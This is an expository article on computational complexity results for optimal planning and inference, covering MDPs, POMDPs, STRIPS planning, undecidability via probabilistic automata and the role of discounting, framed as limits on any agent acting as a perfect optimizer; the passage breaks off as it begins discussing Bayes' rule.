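# Computational intractability of optimal planning and inference as a limit on any agent

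## What would a perfect optimizer have to compute, and what does "intractable" mean?

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Researchers have applied it to two tasks that any goal-directed agent faces: planning, which means choosing what to do, and inference, which means working out how likely different states of the world are, given the evidence. They have shown that no feasible computer can always find the exact best answer to general versions of either task. Some of the proofs are unconditional, while others assume a conjecture that nearly everyone in the field believes. A few versions of planning have no algorithm that solves them at all. Writers on rationality and artificial intelligence often cite these theorems to argue that no physical agent, human or artificial, can be a perfect optimizer. Whether the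 theorems support that conclusion depends on what a perfect optimizer has to compute and on what "hard" means in a theorem.

### The ideal and Simon's objection

The perfect optimizer is an ideal from economics and decision theory. It lists every action it could take, assigns a utility V(s) to every possible outcome s, and computes the probability P_a(s) that s will follow if it chooses action a. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of V(s) × P_a(s) over all outcomes. An agent that acts many times has to choose a policy instead of a single action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have observed. The agent still needs exact probabilities, and it must evaluate every policy to find the one with the highest expected utility.

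In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon objected that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity. Using chess as his example, he estimated that the middle of a game allows about 10^24 legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, an approach he later called satisficing, he could settle each of two test positions after examining fewer than 100 continuations.

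This was an empirical claim about people, and Simon allowed that the unconscious mind might be a better decision-maker than the conscious one. It leaves open whether a machine with faster hardware or a cleverer program could do what a chess player can't. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, extends Simon's point to artificial agents. He states that they generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures, but he offers this as a framing, without a proof. A proof would have to come from complexity theory. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the theory bears on the ideal because even agents with perfect information about the world will often find the prescribed choice intractable to compute.

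### A robot with a poor camera

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a parcel across a building. The short route is an aisle that pallets block half the time, and the long route is always open. The robot scores 20 for taking the aisle when it is clear, loses 40 if it gets stuck there, and scores 10 for taking the long route. Its camera can check the aisle from a distance, but each look subtracts 1 from the score. The camera is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent between looks.

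With a perfect camera, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for moving between states under each action, and a reward for each move. The agent always sees the current state. The poor camera makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a table of their probabilities. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, treat the MDP as the special case of a POMDP in which the observation always reveals the state.

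Since the robot can't see whether the aisle is clear, it has to work with a belief state, its probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and seen. Before it looks, it gives "clear" a probability of 50%. One reading of "clear" raises that to 80%, and a second raises it to 94% (0.64 divided by 0.68). At 80%, entering the aisle has an expected score of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is worse than going round. At 94% the expected score is about 16.5. If the robot may look at most twice, its best policy is to look once, go round if the reading is "blocked", look again if it is "clear", and enter only after two "clear" readings. That policy is worth 10.7 on average, against 10 for going round without looking. (So all this calculation gains the robot 0.7 points.)

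Now suppose the robot makes ten decisions in a row, choosing among three actions each time and getting a two-valued reading between decisions. Across the ten decisions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible sequences of past readings. A policy assigns an action to each sequence, so there are 3^1023 policies, or about 10^488, which is far too many to evaluate one by one.

But a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The number of routes between two towns also grows very quickly as the road map grows, yet a satnav finds the shortest one without listing them all. To prove that a problem is hard, we have to show that no such method exists for it.

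Inference has its own standard model, the Bayesian network. Suppose the designer wants to describe why the camera errs. Pallets are more likely after a delivery, and the reading depends on whether there are pallets and whether the lens is dirty. An arbitrary joint distribution over these four yes/no facts needs 15 numbers. A network that draws an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly influences needs only 8, with one each for the delivery and the lens, two for the pallets, and four for the reading. With thirty yes/no facts, each directly influenced by at most two others, 120 numbers are enough, while a full table would need over a billion. But a compact network doesn't guarantee that the probabilities one wants are easy to compute.

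### Instances, reductions and classes

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite set of instances, usually with a yes-or-no answer to each. An instance is one case, such as one map with one start and one goal, and its size n is the length of its written description. An algorithm for the problem is a single procedure that answers every instance correctly. Bernstein and colleagues turn an optimization task into a yes-or-no problem by asking whether any policy is worth at least some threshold K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who has the best policy and its value can compare that value with K.

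A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the size of the input, such as n^2 or n^3. A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm is slow or wrong on some instances, even if those instances are rare. Average-case hardness is stronger because it requires every efficient algorithm to fail on a sizeable share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution.

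Problems can be compared for hardness by reduction, which means translating one problem into another. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into five time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. This becomes a colouring problem if each exam is a dot and two dots are joined when some pupil sits both exams. A timetable exists exactly when five colours are enough to colour the dots so that no joined pair shares a colour. The translation is fast, so any fast method for colouring would give a fast method for timetabling, and colouring is therefore at least as hard as timetabling. To prove a new problem hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one, not the other way round. A problem is hard for a class of problems if everything in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

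The classes that matter for planning and inference are these:

| Class | What its problems have in common | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time is enough to solve them | Is there a route to the airport shorter than 50 km? |
| NP | Polynomial time is enough to check a proposed answer | Can these wedding guests sit round one table with no two enemies side by side? |
| #P | The task is to count the candidates that pass such a check | How many such seatings are there? |
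| PP | The question is whether most candidates pass such a check | Do more than half of all seatings keep the enemies apart? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes | Can the player to move force a win from this position in the board game Hex? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time is enough to solve them | Can White force a win from this chess position, with no limit on the length of the game? |
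| NEXP | Exponential time is enough to check a proposed answer | Can these tiles, with rules on which may touch, cover a square floor 10^30 tiles wide? |

The board games belong in the table only if the board can grow to n × n, since a board of fixed size has finitely many positions. The floor example works because its width takes one short line to write down, while a proposed tiling would have 10^60 entries. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of constraints on true-or-false variables can all hold at once.

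Among the classes of yes-or-no problems, P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in NEXP. PP lies between NP and PSPACE. A problem solvable with polynomial memory (PSPACE) never needs more than exponential time (EXPTIME), because a machine with B bits of memory has only 2^B memory configurations, so after about that many steps it must either stop or repeat itself forever.

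### How strong is a hardness result?

Most results in this area are conditional. An NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem has none unless P = PSPACE. Aaronson reported in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assume P ≠ NP, although nobody had proved it. The assumption that P ≠ PSPACE is safer because NP lies inside PSPACE. If P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PSPACE, but P could differ from PSPACE even if P = NP.

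No conjecture is needed to show that EXPTIME-complete and NEXP-complete problems are outside P. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved that more time lets a machine solve more problems, and P ≠ EXPTIME follows from this. Aaronson sketches the argument, a scaled-down version of Turing's proof about the halting problem. If a fast machine could always simulate a slow one, one could build a slow machine that uses the fast simulation to predict its own output and then outputs something else, which is a contradiction. Every problem in EXPTIME reduces to any EXPTIME-complete problem, so a polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem would give one for all of EXPTIME, contradicting P ≠ EXPTIME. NEXP-complete problems are also outside P, because NEXP contains EXPTIME.

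At least one of P ≠ NP, NP ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME must therefore be true, but as of 2011 nobody had proved any of the three.

An undecidable problem has no algorithm that answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show this, but no general procedure can always tell a program that will never stop from one that hasn't stopped yet. But undecidability is a worst-case notion, and many individual programs obviously halt.

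### What faster hardware buys

If a method takes 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, a machine a thousand times faster can solve a problem of size m in the same time, where 2^m = 1,000 × 2^n. This gives m = n + log₂ 1,000, or about n + 10. If the method takes n^3 steps instead, then m^3 = 1,000 × n^3 and m = 10n.

A machine that performs a billion steps a second completes 3.6 × 10^12 steps in an hour. In that time it can solve instances up to size 41 with the 2^n method and up to about size 15,300 with the n^3 method. A machine a thousand times faster can reach sizes of 51 and about 153,000, respectively.

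Treating polynomial time as tractable and exponential time as intractable is a convention, and it has exceptions on both sides. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be far more useful in practice than one taking n^10000. Some running times are neither polynomial nor exponential. Quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson defends the convention on the evidence that polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be usable and exponential ones unusable, but he leaves open why this is so.

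### Why the theorems should apply to any physical agent

The theorems are about Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing defined in the 1930s. Brains and chips are not Turing machines, so applying the undecidability results to them relies on the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical device can compute. *Computing over the Reals* notes that without the thesis, a proof that Turing machines cannot solve a problem does not show that no device can.

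Intractability is about speed, so applying it to physical agents requires a stronger assumption than the ordinary Church-Turing thesis. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) states the extended Church-Turing thesis precisely: for any reasonable model of computation, there is a polynomial p such that a Turing machine, with access to random bits if needed, can simulate T steps of the model in at most p(T) steps. Since a polynomial of a polynomial is also a polynomial, under this thesis, if some brain or robot solved an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, such a Turing machine could too, by simulating it.

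It has been proved that no deterministic machine can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time. Nobody has proved the same for machines that use random bits, but there is strong evidence, due to Impagliazzo and Wigderson, that randomness gives at most a polynomial speed-up.

Neither thesis is a theorem. They are claims about physics, and people test them by looking for counterexamples. One popular candidate is the soap film that forms around pegs between two glass plates dipped in soapy water. The film is supposed to settle into the shortest network of lines joining the pegs, and finding that network is an NP-hard problem. Aaronson tried this with three to seven pegs for *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often settled into a worse one and sometimes failed to connect all the pegs. The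 experiment was small, but the explanation is general. A physical system moving toward lower energy can get stuck in a state that has less energy than nearby states but not the least possible.

More processors don't help much either. As Aaronson points out, whatever 10^20 processors do in time T, one processor can do in time 10^20 × T. For a method that takes 2^n steps, using 10^20 processors raises the largest feasible n by about 66.

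Quantum computers are the serious exception. They can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, which no known classical algorithm does, and *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020) describes the extended thesis as widely thought to be wrong. Its replacement substitutes a quantum computer for the Turing machine. But as far as anyone knows, quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which is what matters for planning and inference. An n-bit quantum computer involves 2^n numbers at once, but a measurement yields only one candidate answer. Grover's algorithm can make the right candidate appear after about 2^(n/2) steps, a quadratic speed-up over the 2^n steps of brute force. In the one-hour example above, this would raise the limit from 41 to 83 if a quantum step took no longer than an ordinary one.

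Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani showed that no quantum algorithm can do essentially better if all it does is test candidates. But real problems have structure that an algorithm might exploit, and Aaronson acknowledged in 2005 that nobody could rule out a quantum algorithm that does so. He proposed treating the intractability of NP-complete problems as a working principle of physics, comparable to the impossibility of signalling faster than light. Conditional results about physical agents depend on this assumption, which is well motivated but unproven, and somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

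### Growth and the single instance

All of these theorems concern how the computation required grows over an infinite family of instances, so they imply nothing about one instance of fixed size. Any single yes-or-no instance is solved by either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no", and a lookup table solves any finite collection. So it makes no sense to call one particular map NP-hard or one particular program undecidable. The warehouse robot's choice, for example, took a few lines of arithmetic, whatever may be true of POMDPs in general.

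Critics have used this to argue that complexity theory has no bearing on the physical world. Aaronson replies that a statement about growth is shorthand for many statements about particular sizes. His example is that no physical procedure can decide in general, within 10^80 seconds and with at least a 2/3 probability of being right, whether a network of 10^8 points contains 10^7 points that are all joined to one another. This is a definite claim about the world, but it is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the best algorithm took 1.000000001^n steps, or about 1.1 steps when n = 10^8.

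Few bounds have been proved for a fixed input size. Aaronson cites a result by Stockmeyer and Meyer that, for a simple problem in logic, a circuit that solves every instance of size 610 needs at least 10^125 gates, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A particular formula of that length may still be easy to solve.

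## How hard is it to find the best plan?

Known results range from problems solvable in polynomial time to problems that no algorithm can solve. The difficulty depends mostly on how the instance describes the states, how much the agent can see, and whether there is a last step. An instance can list its states one by one or describe them compactly with yes/no facts, in which case thirty facts can describe about a billion states. In the table below, a fixed horizon is a number of steps that the instance sets in advance, no larger than the size of the instance. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXP.

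| Planning problem | States | Complexity | Is there a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Listed | P-complete | Yes |
| POMDP with no observations, fixed horizon | Listed | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| POMDP, fixed horizon | Listed | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Deterministic planning, state visible | Compact | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| MDP | Compact | EXPTIME-complete | No |
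| No observations, goal must be certain | Compact | EXPSPACE-complete | No |
| POMDP with no last step | Listed | Undecidable | No algorithm of any speed |

### Working backwards

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. If the building attempt fails, an existing moat collapses half the time. The builder always sees what is standing, so this is an MDP, with four states (moat or no moat, castle or no castle).

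Suppose the builder has two actions left and no moat. It helps to start from the end. With one action left the builder should obviously build, which works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without. With two left, building now gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, while digging now gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. So the builder should skip the moat and build twice. (If one carries the calculation further back, the moat turns out never to be quite worth digging, however many actions remain.)

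This method is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. For each number of remaining steps and each state, it stores the value of the best continuation and uses it to compute the values for one step earlier, so it never has to compare whole policies. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives the running time as about K^4, where K bounds the number of states, actions and time steps. The method sums over up to K possible next states for each of up to K^3 combinations of time step, state and action. With K = 100 this comes to 10^8 operations, which take a tenth of a second on a machine that does a billion a second.

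*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in a Markov decision process whose states are listed explicitly is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The paper concluded that highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve this problem very fast, although they can do so for its deterministic versions.

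### Large worlds with short descriptions

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states can still be too slow to use. A list of states is always exponentially long in the number of facts that describe them, as Liberatore (2004) points out, so planning researchers write compact descriptions instead. With thirty yes/no facts and ten actions, a planner that checks every possible next state needs about 10^19 operations to work back a single time step. The machine that took a tenth of a second above would need about 365 years.

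No method exploits the compact description to avoid the list in general. The reason is easiest to see by starting with planning in which nothing is random. The classic language for such planning is STRIPS, from the early 1970s. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete.

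Finding the best plan is hard partly because plans can be enormously long. Suppose an agent has a row of n switches, all off, and one action for each switch. Each action turns its switch on and every switch to the left off, and the agent can take it only when that switch is off and all those to its left are on. The switches then work like a binary counter, and the agent can get them all on only by counting up through every number. With thirty switches that takes 1,073,741,823 actions, although the problem's description fits on a page.

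A planner with polynomial memory cannot store such a plan, but it can determine whether one exists. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with n facts it has fewer than 2^n actions. To check whether the agent can get from state A to state B in at most 2^n actions, the planner tries every possible halfway state M and checks whether the agent can get from A to M, and then from M to B, in at most half as many actions each. It checks each half the same way. The halving stops after n rounds, and the planner has to store only one halfway state per round. The problem therefore belongs to PSPACE, although this method can take a very long time.

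To prove hardness, one translates any computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning problem. The facts record the memory's contents, each action carries out one step of the machine, and the goal is the state in which the machine outputs "yes". A plan exists exactly when the machine outputs "yes".

Finding the best plan is in the same complexity class as finding out whether any plan exists. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* reports that deciding whether there is a plan, finding a shortest plan and finding a lowest-cost plan are all PSPACE-complete. Keeping the actions simple does not help much. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that Bylander's result already holds when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. When actions are limited to one precondition and one effect, the problem is still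 NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP.

Randomness also makes compact planning harder, even if the agent sees everything. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with a high enough probability is EXPTIME-complete. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete.

Exponential time is enough because a planner can list every state and then run a polynomial-time method on the list. Littman showed that nothing much faster will do, starting from a two-player game that Stockmeyer and Chandra had proved EXPTIME-hard. The players take turns flipping true-or-false variables, each from a separate set, and the first to make a given formula true wins. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* uses the same game but replaces the opponent with random flips.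 The agent earns 1 per step until a random flip makes the formula true, and 0 forever after. If any replies defeat the agent's strategy, the random flips will eventually produce them, so the agent can average 1 per step only with a strategy that beats every possible reply. Finding the best policy would therefore determine who wins the game, which no polynomial-time algorithm can always do.

Littman and colleagues object that these theorems cover plans no agent could use, since it hardly matters whether a successful plan exists if writing it down takes exponential space. They asked instead whether there is a successful plan of polynomial size. For fixed sequences of actions, they proved this problem complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that one can solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. As far as anyone knows, NP^PP is easier than EXPTIME, but it still contains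 all of NP. Even for a given sequence of actions, deciding whether it reaches the goal with at least a certain probability is PP-complete, because it amounts to counting the chance outcomes in which the sequence works.

### When the agent can't see the state

Partial observability makes planning hard even if the instance lists every state. The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its future, so one can treat each belief state as a state of a new MDP. But dynamic programming can't work backwards through all of these states as before, because there are infinitely many, and even the number that the agent could reach may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

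A planner can instead explore the tree of possible futures. From the current belief, it tries each action, works out the probability of each observation, and repeats the procedure from each updated belief. If the horizon is fixed, it needs only polynomial memory, because it stores only the branch it is working on. With three actions, two camera readings and ten decisions, the warehouse robot from the earlier example has a tree of 3^10 × 2^9 branches, or about 30 million, far fewer than the 10^488 policies it would otherwise have to compare. But at a billion branches a second, twenty decisions would take about three weeks and thirty would take 3.5 million years.

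(The actual robot has a shortcut, since only the numbers of "clear" and "blocked" readings matter and not their order.)

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that there is no such shortcut in general unless P = PSPACE. Their proof starts from quantified formulas, which have a list of clauses, with either "there is" or "for every" before each variable. A clause is true when at least one of its conditions holds. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. It resembles a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables, an opponent sets the "for every" variables, and the first player wins if every clause is true.

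Given a formula with n variables and m clauses, the reduction builds this POMDP:

1. A random draw picks one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m. The agent doesn't see which.
2. The process goes through the variables in the order of the formula. At a "there is" variable, the agent chooses true or false. At a "for every" variable, a fair coin decides, and the agent sees the result.
3. A hidden marker records whether the drawn clause has come true yet.
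4. After the last variable, the agent pays 1 if the drawn clause is still false, and nothing otherwise.

The translation is fast because the resulting problem has only about 6mn states and 2n + 2 steps: one for the draw, two for each variable (setting it and updating the marker), and one for the payment. The journal printed 2m + 2, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in a one-line *Erratum*.

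For any sequence of coin flips, the chance that the agent incurs a cost equals the share of clauses that end up false. Its expected cost is zero only if every clause comes true for every sequence of flips, because any failure has a positive probability. A policy that achieves this is a winning strategy for the first player. The lowest expected cost is therefore zero if the formula is true and positive if it is false.

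For example, the formula might be "there is an x such that for every y there is a z" with the clauses (x or y), (not y or z) and (y or not z). The agent sets x to true, which satisfies the first clause. The other two clauses hold exactly when y and z have the same value, so the agent waits until the coin flip determines y and then sets z to match. All three clauses are true however the coin lands, and the cost is 0.

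Suppose instead that the agent has to set z before it sees y. If it sets z to true, every clause holds when y comes up true, but the clause (y or not z) fails when y comes up false. The agent then incurs a cost of 1 with probability 1/3, so the expected cost is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If it sets z to false, a clause fails when y comes up true, and the expected cost is again 1/6. Setting x to false raises the expected cost, so 1/6 is the best possible. The clauses are the same as before, but the new order corresponds to a different formula ("there is an x and a z such that for every y…"), which is false.

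Hiding the clause is what makes the POMDP hard. If the agent knew which clause it had drawn, it could satisfy that clause alone and ignore the rest. With the two clauses "x" and "not x", an agent that sees the draw never pays, while an agent that doesn't see it pays half the time whatever it does. Because it doesn't know, it has to act well for all the clauses at once. The construction needs no noisy sensors, either. Some parts of the state are visible and others are not, and *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* notes that exact planning is PSPACE-hard even with deterministic observations. (Some restrictions on what the observations leave hidden do make planning easier.)

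Removing all observations lowers the complexity to NP-complete. If the warehouse robot's camera were broken, its policy for ten decisions would be a list of ten actions, and there would be 3^10 = 59,049 possible lists. Anyone can check a proposed list in polynomial time by updating the probabilities one action at a time. The problem is still NP-hard because the same reduction works for formulas with only "there is" variables, and deciding whether those are true is the satisfiability problem. The best policy without a camera is easier to find, but it can't do better than the best policy with one.

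The difficulty depends on whether the states are listed individually or described compactly by a set of true-or-false facts. Rintanen (2004) describes the compact version, in which the agent gets no observations, doesn't know exactly where it starts or what its actions will do, and has to reach the goal with certainty. A plan is just a list of actions, but deciding whether one exists is EXPSPACE-complete. With n facts there are 2^n states, and the agent has to track which of them are possible, so there are about 2^(2^n) sets of possible states that a plan might have to pass through. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) also found that the complexity of finite-horizon problems ranges up to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the problem is described, and that some of these problems are provably intractable.

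### Why advance computation doesn't help

Planning in advance probably does not remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, most likely, an optimal policy for a POMDP has no efficient controller, meaning one that uses polynomial time and memory while the agent acts, even if unlimited computation goes into preparing it. A factory could spend years of computer time on a robot's policy before installing it, and the robot might still need too much time or memory to act optimally.

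The argument is short. Suppose that every POMDP did have a controller that was short, fast and optimal. To find out whether a quantified formula is true, translate it into a POMDP as above and ask:

*Is there a short controller such that, for every sequence of coin flips and every clause, the controller makes the clause true?*

If the formula is true, the optimal controller passes this test and is short by assumption, and if the formula is false, no controller passes. The answer to the question is therefore yes exactly when the formula is true. The question has only two quantifiers, one "is there" followed by one "for every", while the original formula could have had thousands in alternation. Questions of this form, with a quick check at the end, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (NP, which has only an "is there", is at the first). The assumption would therefore place everything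 in PSPACE at the second level, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

This argument assumes only that the controller exists, however it was found, so no amount of preparation helps. For some POMDPs, the optimal policy apparently has no description that is both short and fast to use. A lookup table with one entry per history would give the right actions quickly, but it would be exponentially large.

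The corollary applies only when the controller must be exactly optimal and every POMDP in the family must have one. Many POMDPs have tiny optimal controllers, including the warehouse robot with two looks, whose controller can be described in a sentence.

### When there is no last step

All the results so far for listed POMDPs fix the horizon in advance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open what happens without a horizon, and the question went unanswered for over a decade. Madani, Hanks and Condon settled it in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999), proving that no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

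Their reduction starts from probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. After each letter it moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts the word if it ends in one of a designated set of states, so each word has some probability of acceptance. Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that such an automaton is the same thing as a POMDP without observations, where letters are actions and a policy is a word. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists therefore means deciding whether the automaton accepts some word with a high enough probability, which researchers already knew to be undecidable.

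That result comes from a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle provides several kinds of tile, with unlimited copies of each. Every tile has a string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to lay some tiles in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. For example, if tile A has 1 on top and 101 below, and tile B has 011 on top and 1 below, then A followed by B spells 1011 on both halves. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a row exists, because nothing limits how long the row might have to be.

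An automaton can compare the two strings even though it has far too little memory to store them. Fijalkow's presentation treats each string as a binary fraction, so that 1011 becomes 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. An automaton can accept a string with exactly this probability by flipping a coin at each digit. On heads it reads the next digit, and on tails it accepts if the current digit is 1 and rejects if it is 0. A 1 in the first position therefore adds 1/2 to the probability of acceptance, a 1 in the second adds 1/4, and so on.

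We can now build an automaton that picks the top or bottom half of the tiles with equal probability. If it picks the top, it accepts with probability equal to the top fraction. If it picks the bottom, it *rejects* with probability equal to the bottom fraction. Its probability of acceptance is p = ½ × top + ½ × (1 − bottom), which is exactly 1/2 when the fractions are equal. (All the strings here end in 1, which rules out pairs like 1 and 10 that stand for the same fraction.) For A followed by B, p is 0.5. For A alone, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.625, so p is 0.4375.

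To turn "exactly 1/2" into a threshold, we can run two independent copies and count a success only if the first accepts and the second rejects. If each copy accepts with probability p, the success probability is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only when p = 1/2. For example, tile A alone gives 0.246, and A followed by B gives 0.25. So an agent that lays tiles blindly has a plan with success probability of at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a plan exists could also decide whether any given tile puzzle has a solution, which is impossible.

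A gap of 0.004 decides the matter here, but the difficulty is not limited to thresholds that the agent can hit exactly. Condon and Lipton proved in 1989 that no algorithm can even approximate the best success probability. Fijalkow gives a simple explanation, using a game built around an automaton that accepts some word with probability x. A fair coin flip places the player on the left or the right, but the player can't see which. The player then repeats the word n times. Each repetition keeps a player on the left there with probability x, and a player on the right there with probability 1 − x. Otherwise the round is void and a new one begins. A player who is still on the left at the end of a round wins, and one who is still on the right loses.

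If x is even slightly above 1/2, surviving on the left is more likely than surviving on the right, and longer rounds can make the imbalance arbitrarily large. With x = 0.6, ten repetitions per round and 1,024 rounds, the player wins with a probability of about 94%, and this approaches 100% in longer games. If no word has a probability above 1/2, the player wins at most half the time. No algorithm can decide whether any word has a probability above 1/2, so no algorithm can distinguish games the player can win nearly 100% of the time from games the player can win at most 50% of the time.

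As with the halting problem, a computer can still confirm a "yes" answer, by trying all finite plans in order of length until it finds one that beats the threshold. If no such plan exists, the search never ends.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) gives the full version of the theorem, which covers most of the goals one might set for an agent whose task has no last step. It is undecidable whether some policy beats a given threshold for total reward, discounted reward (in which later rewards count for less), average reward per step, or the probability of avoiding bad states. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) still cites the discounted result as current.

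Some cases are decidable. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that an algorithm can decide whether some strategy reaches a target with probability 1. They also present a class of POMDPs for which the best probability of reaching the target can be computed to any precision.

Restricting an agent to finite memory makes some planning problems decidable, but not others. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, studied whether a controller can guarantee, with probability 1, that the long-run average reward reaches its maximum of 1. This question is undecidable if the controller may have unlimited memory and EXPTIME-complete if its memory must be finite. But if the target is any fixed average below 1, the question is undecidable even for finite memory. Requiring memory to be finite doesn't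 limit its size, so there are still infinitely many controllers to consider. An explicit size limit helps more. Rintanen showed that for compact POMDPs with average rewards, deciding whether there is a good enough policy of polynomial size takes at most exponential time.

### What discounting rescues

Finding the exact answer is undecidable for all the goals above, but Madani and colleagues (2003) extend this result to approximation only for undiscounted goals. With discounting, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best value.

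Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1 and that the discount factor is 0.99, so that a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the agent has to wait. Everything after step T is then worth at most

0.99^T + 0.99^(T+1) + 0.99^(T+2) + … = 100 × 0.99^T.

This is at most 0.1 when 0.99^T is at most 0.001, which takes about 690 steps. The planner can solve the problem for the first 690 steps and ignore the rest, and its policy's total will be within 0.1 of the best possible, where totals can be as high as 100. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes the same reduction from approximate discounted planning to a finite horizon.

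In the discounted case, the exact question is still undecidable only because the value of the best policy, V, can exactly equal the threshold, K. The planner can solve the problem for longer and longer horizons, each time getting a narrower interval that must contain V. If V differs from K, even by a tiny amount, the interval will eventually lie entirely on one side of K, which answers the question. The procedure runs forever only if V equals K, and an agent loses nothing by failing to detect that they are equal.

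Rintanen objects to relying on discounts. He argues that for a robot or a software agent that takes a great many actions, there is typically no reasonable interpretation of the discount and no reasonable upper bound on the number of steps, so the average reward is the better measure. He may well be right that average reward is the more natural model. But a physical agent takes only finitely many actions before it breaks down, and the problem is decidable for any given number of actions. Undecidability is therefore a weak argument against a perfect optimizer in the physical world. The PSPACE and EXPTIME results are much stronger arguments because they apply to agents that take finitely many actions.

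Planning can still be hard after the horizon is cut off. With two possible observations per step, an agent that makes 690 decisions could face about 10^207 different histories. A discount factor closer to 1 requires a longer horizon. At 0.999, keeping the error at 0.1 takes about 9,200 steps. Littman and colleagues note that compact problems may need discount factors exponentially close to 1, and then the number of steps is exponential too. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* tested a solver for a related problem, in which the agent doesn't know which of several POMDPs it is in, and the longest horizon among the instances it solved was seven steps. Even finding a policy that is close to optimal over the shorter horizon can be hard. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk found that for several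 kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such a policy unless classes such as P and NP coincide.

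## How hard is it to work out exact probabilities from evidence?

An agent that can't see the state has to work out how likely each state is before it can plan. The warehouse robot did this with one line of arithmetic per camera reading, because it had only two states to consider. Updating stays easy as long as the model lists its states one by one, since the agent can reweight each in turn. With a compact model, such as a Bayesian network, computing an exact probability can be intractable even when the agent has no decisions to make.

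### The sum in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

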